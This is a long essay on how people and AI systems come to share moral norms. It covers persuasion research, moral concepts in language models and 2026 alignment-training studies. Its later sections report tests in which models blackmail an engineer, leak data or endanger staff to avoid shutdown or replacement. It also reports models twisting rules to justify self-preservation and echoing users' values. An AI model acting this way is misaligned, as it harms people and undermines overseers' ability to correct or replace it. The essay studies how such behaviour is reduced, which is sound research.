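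But people may agree with a reason that a researcher suggests even if they didn't base their judgement on it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues therefore used a stricter test in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. They counted harm as the basis of a participant's judgement only if the participant mentioned it unprompted, agreed with it when asked and applied it consistently to other cases. Few participants did all three, and some dumbfounding reappeared.

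Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than the original interviews suggested. It is also weak evidence about ordinary disagreements, because the researchers designed their stories to remove every reason people usually give. Ruth, by contrast, could point to Leo's face and six guests.

### From a seminar to a sandwich

It is easy to change what someone says about a dilemma. A philosophy course exposes people to reasons for longer, and *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) found that students' views on matters such as abortion or eating meat shifted after taking one. The paper attributes the shift to students relying less on their intuitions.

 

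In 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a study that looked at what students bought for lunch. It involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some read an article on the ethics of eating meat and the rest read one on charitable giving. Both groups could also watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

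Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The argument was followed by a modest change in what students bought, days later and with no teacher watching.

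The design couldn't show which part of the teaching mattered, since the video or the other students' reactions might have caused the change. In a follow-up with 730 students, everyone read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched footage of factory farms. Students again bought less meat, and the footage made no detectable difference to their opinions. This suggests that the effect came from the reading and discussion, though the follow-up had no comparison group that studied something else.

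### Chatbots that argue from principle

A chatbot, unlike a printed list of reasons, can reply to each objection. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on the language model GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and the other argued for whatever had the best overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after another two weeks.

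The researchers wanted to measure concern for rules and concern for consequences separately, because someone who refuses to harm one person to save five might care a lot about the rule or very little about the five. The usual method compares dilemmas in which a harmful act would do more good than harm with dilemmas in which it wouldn't. If "conflict" stands for the former, "no conflict" for the latter, and "reject" for judging the act inappropriate, the two scores are

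C = P(reject | no conflict) − P(reject | conflict)

D = P(reject | conflict) / (1 − C)

C measures concern for consequences and D concern for rules. Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 90% of the dilemmas without a conflict and 50% of those with one. Her C is 0.4 and her D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If an argument about consequences lowers the 50% to 30%, C rises to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75.

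One chatbot argued for concern for rules and the other for concern for consequences, and each raised people's scores on its own side while leaving their other score about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern for rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second study, such shifts carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies.

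These effects are much larger than the ones Stanley and colleagues found. The participants had about 49 exchanges each with a chatbot that stuck to one side, which may explain much of the difference. The first study had no group without a chatbot, but it assigned participants to chatbots at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the chatbots influenced them. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots' reasons caused the effect, because neither chatbot gave verdicts without reasons, and people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered a recommendation rather than an argument.

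A much larger experiment better shows what makes chatbots persuasive. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about more than 700 political issues. The models persuaded people most when they packed their replies with facts and evidence, while tailoring the message to the individual added much less. So people responded to the kind of claim that could be a reason. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so some of the claims that persuaded people were false, though they would have been reasons if true.

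### Talking before a shared choice

Researchers use social dilemmas to study how groups settle what to do. In these games, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player does best by holding back. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Balliet combined the results of many such experiments and found that letting people communicate raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21 standard deviations) than for written messages (0.46).

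Arguments have much less effect when written down, so they probably don't account for the whole effect of talking face to face. Seeing and hearing one another may build trust or a sense of belonging, and it also makes promises easier to believe. In experiments that John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes published in 1988, groups cooperated far more when every member had promised to. Promises use language in a way that a silent demonstration can't replace, and they fit Pettit's account of pledging. But they don't persuade the players that cooperation is good. The players usually know that already and need to know what the others will do.

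In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups in Britain discussed divisive questions, such as immigration and the minimum wage, through a language model called the Habermas Machine. Participants had no direct contact and made no promises to one another. Each person privately wrote an opinion. The model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, people criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

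The participants never met, so liking one another can't explain the result. Their written criticisms shaped the final statement, as reasons should in the kind of discussion Habermas wanted. But people may also endorse a statement because its wording leaves room for their own view, as the councillors did with their ban, so agreement on a text doesn't show that anyone was persuaded by someone else's reason.

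### Where reasons have an effect

Reasons alone don't explain how people first come to agree on what is good. Three-year-olds pick up norms from a single act, and when they justify a punishment to one another, they rely on values they already share. In Rushton's experiment, seeing an adult give something up influenced children more than being urged to give.

The claim that people settle what is good by giving reasons is better supported when they already have a norm and the reasons are meant to change it. An adult's short argument got most children to abandon their way of dividing stickers, and a class on meat changed what some students ate. The effect is large when the listener is young or the conversation is long, about seven percentage points for students' meat purchases, and small when adults read reasons alone after making up their minds. Few of these experiments compared a reason with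 the same recommendation made without one, so they are stronger evidence that talking to people influences them than that the reasons themselves do.

Evidence from groups supports the Institute's remark that people use language to "sync up" more strongly than it supports the Institute's explanation of how they do it. Some of the syncing is persuasion, but much of it is people telling one another what they are going to do.

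## Whether a machine can grasp normative concepts from text

When Ruth told Tom that his remark to Leo was cruel, she relied on him to know what "cruel" means. Someone who didn't know could have memorised her argument and learned nothing from it. A language model has processed the word in many sentences but has never been humiliated in front of other people, and researchers disagree about how far text can make up for that.

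### Four tests of "cruel"

Understanding a word involves several abilities, and a learner may have some without the others. The simplest is using the word correctly in familiar cases, such as calling it cruel to mock a child's stammer but not to beat a friend at chess.

The learner should also apply the word to new cases as competent speakers would. Suppose someone trains a chatbot to imitate a widow's late husband and has it tell her that he never loved her. Few people have come across such a case, but most would immediately call it cruel.

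Understanding why people use the word "cruel" takes more. They use it to condemn those who make others suffer without good reason, and to get them to stop. Someone who understands this can explain why a dentist isn't cruel, and why it matters whether the dentist offered an anaesthetic.

Finally, the learner should accept correction as a competent speaker does, in response to good objections but not bad ones. Ruth amended her rule about cruelty when Tom mentioned the doctor, but she would have had no reason to amend it if he had only raised his voice.

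A clever bully could pass all four tests, so they don't show whether a model will act on the concepts it uses.

### Seeing the same situation

A learner can also misjudge people's values because it pictures their situation differently than they do. For example, an observer may think someone prefers the longer route when that person just doesn't know about the shortcut. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal. People leave out details to save effort, then plan as if those details didn't exist.

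Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person knows where each action leads. Rane and colleagues instead infer her construal, T̃, together with her reward function, R, from the record of her behaviour, D:

P(R, T̃ | D) = P(D | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(D)

Their main example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. If the only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, she will go to the fast-food place. Suppose an observer sees her do this in two towns and choose the bakery in a third, where it is on the street. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both, she picks her preferred place 90% of the time.

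An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked buildings counts two choices for fast food and one for the bakery, and puts the probability that she prefers fast food at 0.9. A second observer allows an even chance that she doesn't know. If she prefers the bakery and doesn't know, the probability of her three choices is 1 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.9. No other combination of preference and knowledge gives more than 0.1. The second observer therefore puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at 0.83.

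Rane and colleagues simulated the same problem in three mazes, where walkers could pass through light-blue gaps in dark-blue blocks. In the hardest case, a walker preferred the pink goal but hadn't noticed the gaps, so it reached that goal in only one maze. Standard IRL confidently inferred that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The two methods did about equally well when the walker knew about the gaps.

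Ignoring construals can harm a learner's performance. Rane and colleagues use a bound on this harm that is proportional to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a misunderstanding can do far more damage when distant rewards count for more.

They also showed the walkers' routes to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest scenario 70% answered correctly, and in the other three 98% or 99% did. Their answers correlated more closely with the joint method (0.97) than with standard IRL (0.76), though each correlation rests on only four scenarios. They had told participants beforehand that walkers might overlook the gaps, so the study shows that people can allow for someone else's construal, but not that they would do so unprompted.

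The misunderstanding in the mazes was factual, but normative concepts can cause the same problem. If Tom thought of his remark only as honest, an observer who assumes he also saw it as cruel will wrongly conclude that he doesn't mind hurting Leo. By calling the remark cruel, Ruth may change how Tom sees it without changing what he cares about.

Extending a value to new cases depends on which cases the learner finds similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, describe a robot whose owner scolds it for stealing sweets. It should learn to avoid other things its owner considers harmful, without having to try them first. In a simple case of their model, a learner knows the scores of two acts, y₁ and y₂, and predicts the score of a new one as

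ŷ = c · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here c is the new act's similarity to each of the old ones, and d is the old acts' similarity to each other. Suppose mocking a stammer and mocking a limp both score −2, and d is 0.6. A learner that represents the trick on the widow as being as similar to those acts as they are to each other (c = 0.6) predicts a score of −1.5. If it instead classes the trick mainly as a software matter (c = 0.1), it predicts −0.25 and might treat the trick as almost harmless.

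Wynn and colleagues tested learners on ten kinds of human value judgement, including fairness and honesty. Learners whose similarity judgements were closer to people's did fewer harmful things while learning and generalised better. This supports McDowell's view that learning from a few cases depends on a shared sense of what counts as similar. Some learners took their similarity judgements from language models, which suggests that a machine could acquire enough of that sense without living a human life.

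### What text reveals about people

Observers can't separate what people want from how poorly they pursue it without making assumptions about people. Armstrong, who helped prove this, argues in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that language models have learned such assumptions from human writing.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had questioned whether the problem mattered in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he beat the chess computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997. Armstrong replied that he had himself tried to lose and failed when playing chess with his young daughter. He wanted to encourage her without making it obvious, but sometimes he couldn't get her to see the winning trick. An observer can tell these games apart only by knowing about championships and children,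 and knowing that $700,000 matters more than the same sum in Monopoly money.

Armstrong gave GPT-3, an early language model, a description of a weak queen move by Kasparov and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The answer was that he definitely did when the opponent was Deep Blue, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter when he was playing her. Models have improved so much since then that these answers only illustrate the argument.

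A commenter found that an earlier version of GPT-3, which OpenAI hadn't trained on human feedback, gave various unhelpful answers to the same questions. The assumptions may have come from text, but human feedback seems to have helped bring them out. Whoever chooses the raters therefore has some influence over which assumptions a model applies.

Armstrong adds that the words must be tied to the world. A system might write very well about "human flourishing" and not mean what we mean by "human" or "flourishing", or it might apply them to future situations in ways we wouldn't. Another commenter replied that text already reflects the world, since people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Armstrong answered that a system with a goal stated in words is under pressure to shift their meaning, because the goal is easier to reach if "flourishing"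 comes to mean telling a survey that one is happy. The commenter suggested having a separate system interpret the words, but the system pursuing the goal might then learn to fool the interpreter.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more basic doubt, which Bender and Koller illustrated with a very intelligent octopus. The octopus intercepts messages between two stranded people and learns to impersonate one of them, but it fails when a good reply depends on something it has never seen. It might learn to condemn mockery and still be unable to tell from someone's face that a joke had hurt them.

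A model can learn about things it has never seen. Freire and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, the model's moves changed. Text may also be a better guide to "cruel" than to "salty", because people often write about the things that largely determine whether a remark is cruel. These include what people said, what they knew and why they said it.

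### When two people mean the same by "good"

Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, they may refer to slightly different things than people's words do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid that people call "water" looks like ours but isn't H₂O. If we say that water is H₂O and our twins say it isn't, nobody is wrong, because we are using the same word for two liquids.

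*Troubles for new wave moral semantics* (Horgan and Timmons, 1992) argued against Richard Boyd's view that a moral word refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it. Suppose that the use of "right" is regulated by good consequences on Earth but by Kantian duties on an imagined planet, Moral Twin Earth. Earth's inhabitants say Jim would be right to shoot one captive to save nineteen, while their twins say he would be wrong. On Boyd's theory, both could be speaking truly about different properties. But both are trying to decide what Jim should do, and as *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, they seem to be disagreeing.

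Horgan and Timmons use the case to defend noncognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, argues that their argument fails. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, which Horgan and Timmons deny in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. But even without accepting noncognitivism, one can accept that people disagree when they give different answers to the same practical question.

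This helps to show when a person and a model disagree. Suppose a model labels Tom's remark "not cruel". If the label only predicts what most reviewers would say, Ruth can accept the prediction and still think the remark cruel. If the model uses the label to decide whether to send Leo a similar message, its answer about what to do conflicts with hers, and she can argue against it.

"Cruel" describes as well as evaluates, so people can still talk past one another when they use it. If Twins used the word only for cold weather, they and Ruth would mean different things by it, so they wouldn't be disagreeing.

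### Moral concepts inside models

Researchers can look for moral concepts in a model's internal activity as well as in its answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five concerns that are basic to morality according to a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which had only been pre-trained, and the other seven were versions of these with further training.

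They used about 200 short scenarios for each concern, many of them written by GPT-5 mini and checked by people. For care, for example, they subtracted the model's average internal activity on other scenarios from its average on the care scenarios. The result was a direction, v, that represented care inside the model.

Yu and colleagues tested the five directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, every direction separated relevant posts from comparison posts, though sometimes only slightly. They report only that a relevant post scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time in every case, when chance would give 50%. They also chose the layer where the separation was greatest, which inflates the figures.

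To find out whether the directions affected the models' answers, they changed the internal activity, h, while the model was working:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concern and a negative one weakens it. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire rose or fell steadily with α. In one Llama model, the researchers also found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. A learner would need this distinction to understand how a remark can be cruel.

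These results suggest that a model acquires some moral concepts from ordinary text, before developers teach it how to behave. Later training made care more distinct in one Llama model but made all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model. However, a questionnaire is a verbal test, and a model could distinguish talk about care from talk about loyalty and still judge a difficult case poorly.

### Do models notice what matters?

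A better test of judgement is whether a model identifies the considerations that bear on a case. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) pairs each of 1,000 dilemmas with a list, written by philosophers, of what a good analysis should include. Models' answers met only about 60–75% of these criteria.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that this result underestimates the models. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written free-form answers, so Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write lists too. On 100 dilemmas, the lists covered between 83.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 89.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the philosophers' points. Four much smaller models covered 81–86%, although their free-form answers had scored below 60%.

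The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' list. But many of the models' extra points concerned good practice in reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions. For points about harms and benefits, the two counts were almost equal, with 878 only in a model's list and 917 only in the philosophers' list.

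Some of the philosophers' criteria were also narrower than the benchmark's rules allowed. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes, which affected 44% of all criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the 13, but their scores rose about as much as the others'.

The revised test may be too easy to distinguish good judgement from adequate judgement, since Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Nobody gave philosophers the free-form task, so we don't know what a good human score would be. Zhu and Lazar argue persuasively that models can identify most of the considerations in a clearly described dilemma. They acknowledge that models may do worse at discovering what matters for themselves, and they cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted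 models' judgements by more than 30%.

Zhu and Lazar also relied on a language model to decide whether answers met the criteria. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this to having students mark each other's homework. It proposes checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features after someone changes details that shouldn't matter.

### Tests that a mimic would fail

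In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. They think existing tests measure performance. The test questions and experts' comments on them may have been in a model's training data, so the model could imitate moral reasoning without doing any. They call this the facsimile problem.

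They propose unusual cases that a model is unlikely to have encountered in training. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* (2026) describes one in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest, but the usual objections to incest mostly don't apply. A model that condemns the donation as incest is probably reacting to the wording of the case.

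They also propose changing one detail at a time. An article about the roadmap gives the example of a lie to one's spouse, which may become acceptable if it is part of planning a surprise party, but not because it is Monday (UAB Reporter, 2026). For "cruel", a tester could move Tom's remark from the dinner table to a private phone call, and then from a Monday to a Tuesday. A competent model's answer might change after the first move but shouldn't after the second.

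The roadmap proposes tests but doesn't report any results. One of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. Haas and colleagues are right that good answers to familiar questions aren't enough to show moral competence, but a lack of suitable tests isn't evidence that models would fail them.

Whether a model can accept correction needs a separate test. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes questioning each step of a model's argument, on the theory that a model that only imitates reasoning will fail when someone challenges a particular inference. The tester should also include bad objections, because otherwise a model that gives in to every objection would seem open-minded.

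### Whose concept, and whose opinion?

Much training text is in English, and Yu and colleagues cite evidence that this tilts models towards the values of rich Western countries. A model that learned "cruel" mainly from such text might apply the word to strict ways of raising children that many parents elsewhere consider loving.

One reply is that a model can learn how several communities use a word and follow whichever usage fits the setting. This works for etiquette but less well for cruelty. If two communities disagree about whether to hit children, as the inhabitants of Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree about Jim, reporting both usages doesn't answer the question. The model needs to know the reasons each side gives, and developers need people from both communities to check whether it has those reasons right. Haas and colleagues suggest this may take an international effort to develop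 tests for different cultures.

Models may also reflect the views of whoever is asking. Yu and colleagues cite research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. IBM Think, a technology news site, describes a study in which Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations with Claude. Claude often echoed the values users expressed, and strongly resisted them in only about 3% of cases. Echoing can be appropriate, as when someone wants help writing a sincere apology, but it is a fault if Tom can get the model to withdraw the word "cruel" just by saying that he wrote the remark himself.

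The tendency varies between models, so learning from text doesn't seem to make it inevitable. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* (2026) reports on a test with 100 ethical dilemmas, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its moral stance more than any other model when its instructions favoured duties or consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would have broken a moral duty. A model that rarely changes its stance isn't necessarily more competent, though, because it should reconsider when it learns a relevant fact, such as Tom adding that Leo had begged everyone at the table to be blunt.

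A sceptic could accept good results on every test and still deny that the model grasps anything. In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, de Wynter (2026) built a simple neural network inside a video game to argue that almost anything could, in principle, produce the same responses as a language model. He concludes that claims about a model's understanding or morality need explicit criteria. The four tests of "cruel" are criteria of this kind, and they measure what a learner can do with a word, regardless of what the learner is made of.

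Seeing the point of the concept is the hardest of the four to interpret. Models can explain why cruelty is bad, but Aristotle would say that someone who has never minded hurting people doesn't fully understand the explanation. Freire and colleagues note that current models lack moral competence if it requires concern for others. Ruth could still teach a guest without such concern that public ridicule is cruel even when every word is true, and he could apply the lesson correctly to new cases.

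## Training on reasons compared with training on examples

A person who has never minded hurting people can learn to recognise cruelty, and a language model might also learn to recognise it without avoiding it. Developers want models that do avoid it, so they have to decide how much of the training should show good behaviour and how much should explain the reasons for it. For years they argued about this mainly on philosophical grounds, but in 2026 several teams ran experiments.

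### What the companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a model specification, a document stating how their models should behave. Anthropic used to give Claude a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a constitution that explains its principles, because it had come to believe that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways.

The constitution by Askell and colleagues says that rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. It keeps a few absolute rules for the gravest cases. Elsewhere it relies on judgement, partly because Askell and colleagues expect principles that a model understands to carry over to new situations better than unexplained rules. For example, suppose they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their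 emotions, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping people, and that could affect its behaviour in conversations about other subjects.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The document now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), these values were already in the old version, and OpenAI reorganised the document to explain why a model should act as it does. For example, a model that helps someone compare job offers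 may take into account that they once asked for predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets them correct it.

OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully reflect the updated Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles, but OpenAI hasn't yet described them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the new version is still a set of rules for action, and that the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened.

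OpenAI had already trained models to reason about its rules. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model first answers requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, reasoning about how they apply. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with scores from another model that can see the rules. The model learns from worked examples of applying a rule, and the methods that followed in 2026 added a stage in which the model reads about the rules before it sees any examples.

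### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes one such method, which Li, Wichers and colleagues developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They start with a model specification and have a language model generate many documents that discuss it, including internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies (The Decoder, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*). They then train a model to predict the text of these documents, as in pre-training, before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. They call the document stage midtraining because it comes between pre-training and fine-tuning.

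Li and colleagues designed the method for cases like that of the robot and the coffee, where one demonstration fitted several explanations. To show the same problem in a language model, they wrote conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might care about affordability, be fond of American things, or simply like those cheeses.

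The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

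Documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. The formula for updating on someone's choices roughly shows why the combination works better. Suppose that, after reading about affordability, the model could become a thrifty assistant with probability 0.45, a patriotic one with probability 0.05, or an indifferent one with probability 0.5. The thrifty and patriotic assistants would each choose cream cheese nine times in ten, while the indifferent one would choose at random. Five examples of choosing cream cheese raise the probability of the thrifty assistant to 0.85 and nearly rule out the indifferent one, lowering its probability to 0.05. But the examples can't separate the thrifty assistant from the patriotic one, because both choose cream cheese equally often, so the thrifty one remains nine times as likely, as it was after the documents alone.

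The Decoder describes a control in which the documents had to explain the preferences as a result of the values. Including both in the same documents wasn't enough. This suggests that the model used the stated connection between them, rather than just picking up a theme.

### An email agent that may lose its job

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, which matters more than a model's opinions about cheese. In agentic misalignment, a model acting as an agent does something unethical to preserve itself or protect its goals. The model in the test manages a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

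The specification for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each demonstration was a simple conversation of one question and one answer. The test was out of distribution because it involved long documents, tools and a temptation that nobody had pointed out.

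Training on the documents and then on the demonstrations reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning the same models on demonstrations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The researchers call this second approach a deliberative alignment baseline, but it includes only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, not the reinforcement learning. The results therefore don't show that training on documents about a specification works better than the full method.

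The test was also closer to the training than it seems. Its format was new to the models, but their training had included a great deal of text about self-preservation, which is what the test measures. An argument about accepting one's own replacement might have no effect on whether a model flatters a customer.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, always with 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents. Training on the documents reduced the number of demonstrations a model needed to do equally well. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they did.

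With enough demonstrations, however, the advantage could disappear. Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment after training on a large number of demonstrations with written reasoning, whether or not it had read the documents. Both versions scored too close to perfect for the test to separate them. This limits the case for documents more than the case for reasons, because the demonstrations that removed the advantage included reasoning. A developer might supply the reasons in a few thousand articles or in tens of thousands of worked examples. The advantage disappeared in only one of the two models, and the researchers ran this part of the experiment only once.

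### Explaining a rule or adding to it

A specification that explains its rules is longer than one that only lists them, so it might work better just because it contains more. Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications built on the same five rules. One listed only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules, which made it as long as the version with explanations. They also gave the models equal amounts of training text about each specification.

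Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. Because one of them was a longer list of rules, this is some evidence against the view that only understanding lets a model handle new situations. It doesn't refute McDowell's argument that no list could be complete, since an incomplete list may still cover most of the situations in a test.

The explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often models reinterpreted a rule to justify harm. In The Decoder's example, a model takes a rule meant to prevent irreversible actions and argues that its own deletion would be irreversible. Qwen2.5-32B misused its rules in this way in 20% of cases after training on the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

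This is what one would expect if the explanations worked as reasons. Someone told only to prevent irreversible actions can apply the rule to whatever suits her, even to saving an email agent from replacement. If she also knows what the rule protects, she can see that it was never meant for that. The Decoder reports, however, that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. Edelman and colleagues made a similar complaint about instructions like "be helpful", though the remedy here was more prose rather than a formal structure.

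### Refusing and explaining the refusal

Another team at Anthropic compared reasons with examples while correcting misbehaviour in the company's own models. In 2025, in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem largely to Claude's safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat and included no tool use. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned in pre-training that AI systems in such stories behave. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

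The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. In each scenario, an AI agent had a strong goal and a chance to achieve it unethically, for instance by sabotaging a competing system. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent didn't take the chance. Training on these transcripts lowered the average rate of misaligned behaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right action in a nearly identical situation.

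The researchers then generated new answers to such scenarios, adding an instruction to the prompt to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model being trained saw only the answers. The model in these answers still refused, but now it also discussed the ethics of the situation. In one answer, an agent under pressure to alter performance data admitted that the measure was unfair, pointed out that changing the figures would be falsification, and planned to object through the proper channels. Training on these answers reduced misalignment to about 3%.

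The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data didn't cause the difference. Private thinking didn't cause it either, because the researchers had switched it off in all these datasets. The reasoning consisted of what the assistant told the user about its choice.

Neither set of refusals was ideal for training, because both resembled the test so closely that a model might learn to behave well only in that kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, since attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. Claude declines to choose a number. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response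 cut off 47,000 customers, and allowing immediate automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

Training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had given Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, the narrower training on scenarios like the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

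This is the best evidence so far that a model can apply ethical reasoning from one kind of case to another. Training the model to advise an engineer about a power grid changed how it responded to its own shutdown, even though such advice doesn't show an AI agent what to do in that situation.

### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic-document training, in which a model learns from generated articles and stories about how it should behave and why. For variety, they had Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI, and write several documents of each subtype. They wanted some documents to criticise the constitution or treat it neutrally, as real commentary would. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web pages or discussed the constitution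 freely, as a student might in a report on her country's constitution.

Models remembered the constitution less accurately and invented more when the researchers rewrote each training document as a conversation, with a question and the document's content as Claude's answer. The difference was smaller on open questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts might teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

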